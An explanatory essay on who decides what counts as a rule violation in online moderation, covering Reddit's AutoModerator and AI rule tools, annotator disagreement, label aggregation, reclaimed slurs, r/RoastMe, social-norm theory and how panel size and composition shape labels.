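# Whose norms define a violation in community moderation: one annotator's view and a community's diverse opinions

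## How a comment comes to be labelled a violation

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on a website. On large sites, software now makes many of these decisions, and much of that software learned from examples. People read comments and gave each one a label, such as "violation" or "no violation", and engineers trained a model to give the same labels. A comment is a violation if it breaks a norm, which is a shared expectation about how to behave in a group, or a rule, which is a norm that a community or platform has written down and says it enforces. People disagree about norms and about whether a particular comment breaks a particular rule, so every label depends on somebody's judgement.

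### One comment, two verdicts

Reddit is a discussion site made up of more than 100,000 communities, or subreddits, each with its own moderators, usually unpaid volunteers, who can remove or approve what others post there. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 24 communities that had chosen to publish their moderation logs, the records of what their moderators approve and remove. One comment in those logs began "fellow europoor here" and went on to joke about keeping some body fat until spring. "Europoor" is internet slang that mocks Europeans as poorer than Americans. AutoModerator, a tool that Reddit supplies and each community sets up, removed the comment because a filter against racism included the word. A human moderator reviewed the removal and reversed it.

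Either verdict can be defended. The word mocks people for where they come from, and a community might reasonably want it removed no matter who uses it. But this writer applied it to themselves, in a remark about their own waistline. A moderation log records what moderators and their tools did with such a comment, but not what the other members thought of it or how a stranger paid to label the same sentence would have judged it.

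### From report to decision

Moderators find some bad comments by reading their own community, but in a large one nobody can read everything. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes how Reddit brings the rest to their attention. Any user can report a comment that they think breaks a rule. AutoModerator checks new comments against patterns written by the community's moderators, and Reddit's own spam detection runs across the whole site. Reported and flagged comments go into the moderation queue, where moderators approve or remove each one. Some stay visible to everyone while they wait, but others have already disappeared from the community, and moderators can find and restore those only through the queue.

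A keyword filter like the one that caught "europoor" only compares strings of letters. In another community in the same logs, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list that enforced a ban on transgender topics. In each case, a person had judged that a certain string of letters was a good enough sign of a violation, and the filter has since applied that decision to comments the person never saw. Horne (2026) notes in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that some AutoModerator rules may be years old and written by people who have since left the community.

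Human review also varies a good deal. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators, all but four of whom used the queue. One of them usually has fewer than 150 items waiting and gets through them in under ten minutes, or about four seconds an item for a list of 150. Most, however, regularly leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation, or to look up the user's history and earlier moderation of the same item. Two moderators may therefore judge on quite different evidence, and they sometimes act on the same comment without knowing it. In Alipour and colleagues' count, about one in seven actions was on a comment that had received opposite actions from moderators, human or automated.

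Keyword lists are hard to keep up as language changes and people learn to dodge them, so platforms moved towards classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns a label to a comment. It typically produces a score, and whoever runs it sets the cutoff above which a comment is sent to the queue or removed. Training extracts the telling patterns from comments that people have already labelled, so nobody has to write a list of suspicious words by hand. Reddit's harassment filter is an example. Android Authority reported in March 2024 that the filter runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and that Reddit trained it on moderators' actions and on content its own enforcement teams had removed. Moderators who clear the queue may therefore be labelling training data, whether or not they think of it that way.

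Since August 2026 Reddit has also offered Rules Hub, a tool in which moderators write a rule in plain language and a language model assesses whether a post or comment goes against the rule's "intent". Moderators choose whether the tool sends a flagged item to the queue, hides it until somebody reviews it, or removes it immediately. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and afterwards they can inspect logs of what the system did and why. Horne reports that moderators from more than 700 communities tested the tool and that newly created communities can use it now, though Reddit does not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub and two related tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but Reddit has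 promised to leave existing arrangements alone until the replacements are proven.

Enforcement of a rule against racism would then depend on what the model's training leads it to classify as racism, and on whether a moderator looks at the result, rather than on whether "europoor" was on a list. Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026) raises the possibility of more wrongful removals as moderators do less of the judging themselves.

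### One rulebook or many

Reddit's arrangement is one of several. Facebook and TikTok moderate centrally. Each company writes one set of standards for everybody and enforces it as uniformly as it can, using automated flagging and contracted professionals. On such a platform, "violation" has a fairly definite meaning, which is that the comment broke the company's rule, though two reviewers may read that rule differently.

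Other platforms leave much of the moderation to their communities. Discord is divided into servers and Twitch into channels, and volunteers moderate each according to local expectations. Reddit's safety teams enforce a content policy across the whole site, while moderators set and enforce further rules for their own communities, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing with the state of California. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers whose administrators write their own rules, and no company enforces a single policy across all of them.

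Where communities make their own rules, a label means little unless we know which community it came from. The same sentence can be a violation in one community and ordinary conversation in another, and communities with similar filters still enforce their rules differently. In the political communities that Alipour and colleagues examined, AutoModerator removed harmless remarks because they contained words like "idiot", and human moderators rarely objected. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues observe in *Decoding the Rule Book* that communities often rely on implicit standards as well as written rules. They recover those standards from past removals, as tables that score words and phrases by how strongly each is associated with removal.

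Community-run moderation brings the decision closer to the people it affects, but only a few people make it. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed moderators of 408 communities, 386 of which had public data. About 42% had more than 100,000 subscribers, yet most had between two and ten moderators.

### How people make the labels

Anyone who wants to train a classifier needs labelled comments, often many thousands, and there are two usual ways to get them.

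One way to label comments is to reuse decisions that moderators have already made. This is cheap, and the decisions come from people who know the community, but they can be hard to interpret. Of the 3.7 million comments in Alipour and colleagues' logs, only 594,000 came with a reason that the researchers could make sense of. Almost 40% of those had entered the log because a whole conversation was under review, and a removal of that sort is weak evidence of whether the individual comment was a violation. Moderators also sometimes reverse their decisions. Alipour and colleagues treated the last recorded action as correct because it was the decision that stood. The "europoor" comment therefore counts as approved, though it would have counted as a removal if the log had ended an hour before the review.

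The other way is to hire annotators, people who label comments so that a model can be trained or tested on them. The organisers collect comments, write guidelines on what to look for, and show each comment to several annotators, since any one person may be careless or eccentric. Many annotators are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and may never have visited the community whose comments they judge.

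The Wikipedia Detox project produced an early and influential collection of 100,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) describes how the comments were labelled. Ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". The instructions defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". This definition depends on the annotator's own reaction and mentions no Wikipedia rule. The workers had to imagine leaving discussions that most of them had presumably never joined.

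Ten answers to one comment are awkward to train on, so developers generally combine them into a single label, a step known as aggregation. The simplest method is majority vote. Suppose five annotators see the "europoor" comment, and two call it a violation while three do not. The majority label is "no violation", so in the finished dataset the comment looks the same as one that all five labelled "no violation". An average keeps more information. If "violation" counts as 1 and "no violation" as 0, the comment gets 0.4 and the unanimous one gets 0. But the average does not show which two annotators saw a violation, or whether they had anything in common.

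Developers treat the result as the ground truth, the set of labels that count as correct when they train or score a model. The term comes from fields such as aerial mapping, where someone can visit a site to check whether a dark patch in a photograph is a forest. Developers can't check a comment's label this way, but they can ask more people, ask different people, or ask a different question.

During training, the classifier produces an output for each comment, a formula (the loss function) measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance. The developers then test the classifier on comments held back from training, which normally carry labels from the same annotators. A classifier that does well has learned to predict those annotators' aggregated judgment of similar comments. If most of them took "europoor"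 for a slur, flagging the joke counts as correct.

Binns and colleagues tested this by changing whose labels counted. From the Wikipedia data they built thirty training sets, ten with ratings from men only, ten from women only and ten from a balanced mix, and trained a simple classifier on each. The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that were toxic by men's labels and 42% of those that were toxic by women's. For the classifiers trained on women's ratings, the figures were 47% and 43%. The choice of group for testing therefore made a larger difference here than the choice of group for training. Binns and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about gender from this, and their classifiers, which used counts of single words and word pairs, are crude by today's standards. But the gap in the scores does not depend on a flaw peculiar to old software. The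 same classifier was more accurate when judged by men's labels than by women's, and testing against only one set of labels would not have shown this. Binns and colleagues write that the norms of automated moderation hinge "on raters' judgements within training data".

### Four possible judges

At least four parties might decide whether a comment is a violation. An annotator reads the comment, often without its context, and applies the guidelines or a personal sense of what is offensive. A moderator knows the community's rules and habits and has the power to act, but may have only seconds to decide. Members who don't moderate have to live with what stays up and what is removed, and they may disagree with one another. The platform has its own policy, which covers every community on the site.

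All four will usually agree on a threat or an advertisement for fake watches, so it makes little difference whom the developers ask. They are more likely to disagree about the "europoor" comment. An annotator with a guideline against ethnic insults might well mark it as a violation, but a moderator let it stand. Some European members may have laughed, others may be tired of the word, and the platform's staff could take yet another view under the sitewide policy. A training set with one label per comment can record only one of these judgments, so the developers have to choose whose to use, and a model trained on it will apply that judgment to people who had no part in making it.

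## What could make a label correct

Whether a label is correct depends on how a violation is defined, so judging the labels takes a definition as well as a choice of who will label the comments. A football referee makes the final decision on offside but can still be wrong, because the laws of the game define offside by the player's position. Moderators can likewise remove a comment by mistake if a violation is defined as a breach of the written rules or of what members expect from one another, but not if it is defined as whatever moderators remove.

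### Five standards

Arguments about moderation appeal to at least five standards, and people often slide from one to another without noticing. A comment might count as a violation because:

- it breaks a rule that the community or platform has written down;
- the community's moderators removed it, or would remove it if they saw it;
- most members would say that it is a violation;
- most of the target group, the people whom the comment is about or against, would say so;
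- posting it is morally wrong, whatever the rules are and whatever anyone thinks.

These standards for correctness tend to lead to different labels for comments whose meaning depends on who is talking to whom, such as an insult that somebody requested or a slur used by members of the group it once targeted.

### An insult by invitation

r/RoastMe is a subreddit where people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to insult them. They hold up a sign in the photograph to show that they have agreed to it. Betuel, in *The strange psychology of Reddit's r/RoastMe*, describes the community, which then had 1.7 million members, and what happened when she volunteered. One commenter wrote that her teeth were like her career in journalism, "yellow and full of gaps".

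A remark about a stranger's yellow teeth would plainly break the rules of many other communities, including r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. Its Rule 2 is "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and the annotator guidelines in *Venire* (2024) extend the rule to heavy passive-aggression, such as telling someone that they lack reading comprehension.

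r/RoastMe's written rules are more permissive, but also vaguer. One of them bans "unfunny abuse" on the grounds that "there's a clear line between humor and abuse", and leaves readers to work out where the line is. Another, "don't be evil", forbids comments that imply a wish for physical harm. The teeth joke seems to pass both. A harder case is the top comment on a photograph of Rob Allam, one of the moderators, who is half Greek and half Lebanese: "Your face says ISIS, but your shirt says Forever 21." Allam told Betuel that the moderators take a strong stance against racist comments, which he called low-effort and unfunny. He also recalled that his own roast had drawn a lot of terrorist jokes, "but hilariously so". An annotator who had only the written rules could not tell from them whether this joke is a violation.

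Moderators don't always wait for the target to object. The morning after Betuel posted her photograph, she found that a moderator had stepped in without her asking, telling the commenters that things were getting "a little vitriolic, heated and decidedly unfunny" and reminding them of the two rules.

Members' views are harder to establish. *Quid rides?*, a study that starts from the users' own point of view, treats roasting as innocuous fun. Kasunic and Kaufman (2018), in *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, found more mixed views when they interviewed sixteen people who had roasted others or been roasted, and analysed over 230,000 comments. Roasters tried to put themselves in the other person's place, and the people they roasted valued even scathing verdicts. But participants still worried about emotional harm, so a member can vote for a joke and still feel uneasy about it.

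The target group may also be larger than it looks. The teeth joke is only about Betuel, who had held up the sign. Allam laughed at the joke about him, but it relies on the idea that a Lebanese face looks like a terrorist's, and other people who look Lebanese have not agreed to be joked about.

Consent matters on most moral views, but few people think it settles everything. In February 2019 a seventeen-year-old with depression posted a photograph and asked roasters for a reason "to end it all". Many refused and offered sympathy instead, without a moderator telling them to. They evidently thought some comments would be wrong even when the target had asked for them.

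### A slur inside the group it once attacked

People reclaim a slur when they take a word others have used to demean them and use it among themselves, out of friendship or pride. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets by people who gave non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for tweets whose slurs seemed harmless but which a classifier had rated highly toxic, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". They turned 109 tweets into templates, inserted different slurs, and asked two transgender or non-binary annotators per sentence whether the result was harmful. The annotators judged each sentence twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then assuming that the author didn't. They labelled 15.5% of the sentences harmful when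 they assumed the author was an insider and 82.4% when they assumed the author was an outsider.

Some of this gap came from the instructions. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a definition that counted a pejorative slur, an attack on a minority and several other acts as harmful only if an outsider committed them. They also dropped 88 instances that one annotator had labelled "harmful" and the other "not harmful". Their figures therefore show how six members of a target group apply a definition that already favours insiders, with the sharpest disagreements removed.

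Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, kept annotators' disagreements and gave them less direction. They chose three slurs, against gay people, Black people and women, and recruited 21 annotators from the targeted groups. For each slur, six to nine annotators labelled 100 posts. They answered several questions, including whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 on this question, and no higher than 0.33 on any question for any of the three slurs. The annotators came from networks of AI researchers, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample, so the scores are not a reliable measure of how divided these groups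 are. But they do show that members of the same targeted group can give different answers.

It may not be clear who belongs to the group that has reclaimed a slur. One trans interviewee did not reclaim a slur against gay people because they thought gay men who aren't trans had reclaimed it, and that they would be using it as an outsider. They also wondered whether removing a post to spare one reader would harm the people who use the word for their own reasons.

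The other standards don't settle whether the tweet about the coworker is a violation either. It breaks a written rule that bans listed words, but not one against attacking people. A moderator in a queer community would probably recognise the tone and let it stand, but moderators and members elsewhere might have to guess who wrote it. People may also disagree on moral grounds. Someone who thinks a slur is wrong because it expresses contempt will see nothing wrong here, while someone else may think that even affectionate use keeps the word in use and hurts people who overhear it.

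Software that scores a text without knowing its author also has to treat the word as either an insider's or an outsider's. Chance and colleagues measured the gap between the share of annotators who would report each post and the post's score from Perspective API, Google's tool for rating toxic text. Across the three words, the average gap was 0.22 when annotators supposed an outsider had written the post and 0.30 when they supposed an insider had. For the slur against Black people, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.42. In effect, the tool scores that word as if an outsider had written it, whoever the author is. The problem seems to be more specific than unfamiliarity with queer speech, since the classifier Detoxify did better on the slang in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, than on Dorn and colleagues' reclaimed slurs.

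### What people do and what they expect of each other

Philosophers who study social norms would divide the question of what "most members would say" into more than one question. The best-known account is Cristina Bicchieri's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), she holds that people follow a social norm because they prefer to, provided they believe that other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that other people think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Both expectations differ from a personal normative belief, which is a person's own opinion about what people ought to do.

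These conditions separate norms from habits. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would carry on if they learned that their neighbours had stopped, so this is not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The conditions also explain how a norm can survive frequent bad behaviour. Insults are common both in r/RoastMe and in an unmoderated forum, so counting them would not distinguish the two. Members of r/RoastMe expect one another to accept an insult to somebody who has held up a sign, and to object if it turns into abuse, whereas members of the unmoderated forum may hate the insults and expect everyone else to hate them too.

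Most of the data a developer can easily get is about behaviour. Posts and votes show what members do, and removals show what moderators do. A survey that asks members whether a comment is acceptable collects their personal normative beliefs. To learn their normative expectations, the developer would have to ask what they think other members would say, and the answers can be surprisingly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call this kind of misjudgment pluralistic ignorance.

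The same could happen with a running joke that most members of a subreddit privately dislike but assume the others enjoy. The joke would be a violation if labels were based on members' own opinions, but not if they were based on what members believe the others think. A developer who wants labels to reflect "the community's view" has to decide which of these to measure.

### Why annotators disagree

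When two annotators label a comment differently, one of them may have made an error. One post studied by Chance and colleagues was about smoking and used a word that is a slur against gay people but also British slang for cigarettes. Anyone who labelled the post an attack on gay men would presumably change the label on learning this. People also get tired or click carelessly. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks, so some disagreements between annotators must have causes other than differing convictions.

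Careful readers may also disagree because a post is ambiguous, in which case there may be no mistake to correct. One post in Chance and colleagues' collection was about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, another thought it was nonsense, and they labelled the post's context in opposite ways. Rules can be ambiguous too. Under the r/ChangeMyView guidelines, members may criticise an argument, but calling it "moronic" is "probably still" rude or hostile. Two annotators could reasonably differ over how much weight to give "probably".

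Annotators may also agree about what the comment means and what the rule covers but differ in their values. Two gay men could both recognise that a slur is meant affectionately, and one could still want it removed because of what the word has meant to him.

A practical way to tell whether a disagreement comes from error, ambiguity or values is to ask what would end it. Pointing out the mistake should end a disagreement caused by error, and a clearer text or rule should end one caused by ambiguity. If the annotators have all the information and still disagree, they probably differ in values. This test is rough because people can be stubborn about mistakes, and a vague rule often hides a conflict that the people who wrote it didn't want to face.

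Xu and Jurgens divide the sources of variation in labels by whether they arise in the data, the task or the annotator. This is useful for building a model, but it groups an annotator's errors with their convictions. To address this, they separate random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. But a systematic difference may still be a mistake, and we can't tell whether it is from statistics alone. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) warn against the opposite confusion, which is to assume that an unusual label is wrong. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is "biased" in the statistical sense, but may be the only one who knows what the comment is about.

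### Guidelines that impose a reading and guidelines that ask for opinions

The people who write an annotation task can do a lot to raise or lower disagreement, and *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that they should do so on purpose. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one specified view of what counts as, say, hate speech, whether or not they share it. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own views.

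To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 crowdworkers in Britain. They chose tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Workers in the descriptive group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful and were told to disregard what others might think. The prescriptive group judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a one-sentence definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

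| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

So most of the disagreement about these tweets was avoidable, but a short definition did not reduce it. The result doesn't show that the second group's labels were more correct, except by the researchers' criteria. Twenty people could presumably agree just as well if the criteria made every reclaimed slur hateful. The contrast between the groups also helps explain why the two studies of reclaimed slurs had such different results. Dorn and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for insiders' sentences, using a detailed definition, while Chance and colleagues gave their annotators no training and asked what they personally would want. The sentences and measures also differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference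 is in the direction that Röttger and colleagues' experiment would lead us to expect.

The choice of guideline depends on the standard the label should meet. A platform that wants to enforce its written policy needs prescriptive labels. Disagreement then means that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps, and outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. A researcher who wants to know what members or a target group think needs descriptive labels from annotators who belong to that group. The drawback is that it is hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless answer. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize datasets made with neither aim in mind, which record neither a consistent policy nor an interpretable range of opinion.

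The wording of the question matters even when the rule is simple. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used invented rules about clothing, school meals, dogs and online comments, each banning three features. Some participants reported whether the features were present, without knowing about the rule, and others judged whether an item broke it. Logically the two answers should match, but people were less willing to find a violation than to report the features that would amount to one. The difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the reports of features therefore found too many violations. A developer who asks annotators whether a comment contains an insult still does not know how many of them would say that it breaks a rule against insults.

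### The case for keeping every label

Merging labels hides differences in values as well as mistakes, and it can produce a label that most of the annotators did not choose. Kucharski gives an example in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, from a dataset of Reddit comments tagged with emotions. Five annotators read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and chose different combinations of emotions, including gratitude, relief and joy. The dataset's makers kept any emotion that at least two people had picked, which left only "approval", a label three of the five had not chosen.

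Perspectivism is the view that developers should keep and model such differences. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms. Weak perspectivists gather many opinions but may still combine them into one label, perhaps after a discussion or a weighted vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels throughout training or testing. Xu and Jurgens credit a 2023 version, by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, with setting out the position formally.

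Basile and colleagues argue that keeping every annotator's label protects minority opinions from the majority and gives users a warning about borderline cases. It also costs more, because each item needs several annotators. Many standard training methods are designed for one label per item, and testing is harder because there is no single answer to score the model against.

Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, say that perspectivists often avoid specifying whose perspectives should count or which disagreements are acceptable. An annotator may label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Somebody has to draw a similar boundary for hate speech, and drawing it is much more contentious when social norms are involved.

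These practical reasons hold even if there is a correct answer. A hospital might keep every doctor's reading of a scan because one doctor may be right when the majority is wrong. Some perspectivists also claim that there is no correct answer, which needs a separate argument.

### Is there a correct label at all?

The argument applies to contested comments, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Competent annotators, who understand both the comment and the question, give it different labels.
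2. No further fact about the comment, its author or the rule would settle which of them is right.
3. A label is correct only if some fact makes it correct.
4. Therefore no label for the comment is correct.

Fleisig and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct label for some tasks, where reasonable people fully understand the question and still disagree. Röttger and colleagues likewise write that with hate speech "there is no single objective truth".

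One objection is that the first premise is true less often than it seems, because much disagreement is error. Supporting evidence includes annotators' inconsistency with themselves and the jump in agreement when Röttger and colleagues supplied detailed guidelines. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) separate offence, which is a reader's own reaction, from hate, which they tie to the stereotypes of a culture. The sentence "women need to be protected" could therefore contain a sexist stereotype even if a reader takes no offence at it. On their view, people without the relevant experience may be unable to recognise a stereotype, in which case their disagreement with people who have that experience reflects a difference in ability.

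This seems right about many cases, but it can't fully refute the first premise. Everyone in Chance and colleagues' study belonged to the group that the slur targets, and they still disagreed. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to know which characteristics make an annotator competent. Without an independent test of competence, we risk calling people competent because they give the answer we expected.

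Another objection to the second premise is that disagreement does not show there is no fact. Basile and colleagues mention a study of ovarian cancer slides in which experts' agreement on grading had a kappa of 0.25, little better than that of Röttger and colleagues' descriptive group. Few people would conclude that there was nothing in the tissue for the experts to be right or wrong about. A defender of the argument can answer that pathologists know what sort of evidence would help, such as another test or the course of the disease, whereas two people who differ over a reclaimed slur may have no further evidence to seek. But a moral realist, who believes that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, will say that a fact can exist even if we have no way to discover it. Philosophers have not settled this question, and a better dataset won't resolve it.

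Many labels can be correct whichever theory of morality is right. "Turning right at a red light is illegal" is neither true nor false until we specify where the driver is, and "this comment is a violation" may be incomplete in the same way. The fuller statement, "this comment is a violation by r/RoastMe's norms", is about what certain people expect of one another. Moral realists, relativists and people who think moral judgements only express feelings can all accept it as true, just as an atheist can agree that Jewish law forbids pork. For comments like the joke about Betuel's teeth, then, the second premise is false, because there is a further fact that we could find by studying the community.

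If a community's members are evenly split over a reclaimed slur, and know that they are, there may be no shared expectation for a comment to break. The accurate label would then be that the community has no norm on the slur, but annotators can usually choose only "violation" or "no violation". Other cases will fall between a clear norm and an even split, where it is vague whether enough members share an expectation for it to count as a norm. Even a true statement about a community's norms doesn't show that the norms are good. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be "neutral", because the bounds of acceptable speech are always open to dispute. Some labels can still be true by a given norm, though the choice of that norm is not neutral.

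### Relativism and pluralism

The fact that communities have different norms doesn't imply that no community's norms are better than another's. The first claim is descriptive relativism, the factual claim that groups differ in their moral views, and comparing r/RoastMe with r/ChangeMyView makes it plausible. The second is close to moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to some group's standards. People have also disagreed about the shape of the earth, though there was a correct answer.

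Value pluralism, a separate view that many people associate with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, holds that there are several genuine values, such as honesty, kindness and freedom, that they sometimes conflict, and that no formula ranks them in every case. A pluralist can think that r/RoastMe and a gentle support group are both good communities that give up different values, and still condemn a forum that torments people who never agreed to take part. A moral relativist can condemn that forum too, but only by some group's standards, which the forum's members may not share.

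A person can want a model to follow local norms without being a moral relativist. Descriptive relativism gives them a reason to look at communities separately, and they can defend deferring to members on ordinary moral grounds, for instance that the members chose to be there and have to live with the result. This leaves open whether deference should have limits.

Cercas Curry and colleagues use "relativism" for the idea that the criteria for a judgement depend on a culture, in contrast to subjectivity, where each person's own perspective counts. On their account, whether a remark is sexist depends on the stereotypes of the culture in which someone makes it, not on the individual reader. Chance and colleagues' interviewees described the slur against women as more flippant in the United States and as a more direct attack on women in several other countries. One subreddit may contain people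 from all of these countries, so it can be hard to say which culture a remark was made in.

### Community standards in American obscenity law

Courts in the United States have had to decide whether to judge obscenity by local or general standards. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court asked whether the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would find that the dominant theme of the material as a whole appeals to prurient interest, meaning an unhealthy interest in sex. This replaced an older test based on the material's effect on especially susceptible people. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Court held that the standards could be local. Chief Justice Burger wrote that people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate.

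*Miller* also protects a work that has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that a jury must ask whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, rather than apply community standards, because a work's value does not vary with its local popularity. Juries still apply community standards when deciding whether a work is prurient or offensive, but a work that most of a town dislikes may be protected for its value.

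A moderation system could divide its questions in a similar way. r/RoastMe's members might decide when a joke has become abuse, while a more general standard determines, for example, whether a comment encourages suicide. The comparison is imperfect, because an obscenity conviction can send somebody to prison, whereas someone whose comment is removed from one community can usually post elsewhere. The general standard in *Pope* also protects speech from local disapproval, while here it would restrict speech that a community might accept.

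The reasonable person standard does not remove disagreement either. Justice Stevens objected in his dissent that some reasonable people would find serious value in a work where others found none. The jurors who have to imagine the reasonable person also each have their own experience.

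## Too few annotators and unrepresentative annotators

Suppose a developer counts a comment as a violation if most members of the community would call it one. Nobody can ask every member about every comment, so a few annotators stand in for the community. Their label can be wrong because there are too few of them or because their views differ from the community's. Developers often respond to doubtful labels by hiring more annotators. This helps if the panel was too small, but it can make the labels worse if the annotators were unrepresentative.

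### A community of 100

In a hypothetical community of 100 members, 30 belong to the group that a comment targets. Of those 30, 24 (80%) call the comment a violation, as do 14 (20%) of the other 70. That makes 38 in all, so most members think the comment is not a violation.

One annotator picked at random will contradict the majority 38% of the time. A random panel of five, deciding by majority vote, will do so about 28% of the time. This happens when at least three of the five say "violation". The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.38³ × 0.62², or about 21%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose the three. The chance of exactly four is about 6.5%, and the chance of all five is a little under 1%.

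A panel of five annotators calls the comment a violation about 94% of the time if all five come from the target group, and about 6% of the time if none do. The table shows how often panels of different sizes would call it a violation, assuming each annotator is drawn independently, as if the community were much larger than 100 but had the same proportions.

| Where the annotators come from | One annotator | Panel of 5 | Panel of 25 |
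|---|---|---|---|
| The whole community | 38% | 28% | 11% |
| The target group only | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Everyone else only | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Adding annotators brings a random panel closer to the community's view, but it makes a panel drawn only from the target group almost certain to contradict that view. One-sided panels also have higher agreement between annotators, a common measure of label quality. Two annotators from the target group will agree 68% of the time, as will two from the rest of the community, but two random members will agree only 53% of the time. A developer who took agreement as a sign of good labels would therefore prefer either one-sided pool to the representative one.

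Whoever recruits the annotators can therefore decide the label without meaning to. In this example, a large panel will choose "violation" if more than half of its members come from the target group, and "no violation" if fewer than half do.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the general principle in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing correctly. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty if each voter's chance is above one half, and falls toward zero if it is below one half.

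The theorem gives a reason to trust large groups only if the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Whether this holds for annotators depends on whose opinion the label should match. In the example, a random annotator has a 62% chance of matching what most members think, and a random panel of 25 has an 89% chance. The chance of matching what most of the target group thinks is 38% for the annotator and 11% for the panel. So a perfectly representative sample of the community would be a very bad panel for a developer who wanted to know what the target group thinks.

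Annotators' chance of being right also has to hold for the particular comment, not just on average. Annotators who judge 95% of comments correctly may still mostly misread one that uses slang they don't know, and a larger panel is then more likely to get it wrong. The votes also have to be independent, which they aren't if, say, the same misleading guideline influences everyone.

### How many annotators are enough?

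Many datasets have three to five labels per comment to limit cost. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran a pilot to find out how much accuracy this loses. They collected ten ratings for each of 200 comments and checked how many ratings were needed before the share of people who called a comment toxic came within 10% of the share among all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments, and five were enough for 78%. They chose five for their main survey.

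The pilot probably overstates slightly how well five ratings work, because the researchers compared the first five with a set of ten that included them. Even so, more than a fifth of the comments had not settled after five ratings. All ten raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, so the pilot can only show how many raters it takes to learn what Mechanical Turk workers think.

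To separate the two problems in real data, we need to know how often panels from the same pool would disagree. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They assembled CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts, and recruited 1,061 annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five annotators from each country labelled each post as hate or not, and a majority vote determined each country's label. The five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

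Each country's label depends on just five people, so disagreement between countries may not reflect a deep cultural divide. Lee and colleagues therefore took the 25 labels for each post, drew two panels of five without regard to country, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for panels from two different countries. So most of the disagreement between the average pair of countries would also have appeared between two randomly drawn panels.

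Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than random panels did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%, far less than chance would explain. For example, panels from four of the countries labelled a joke about Harlem as hate, but the South African panel did not, perhaps because the joke makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood in New York.

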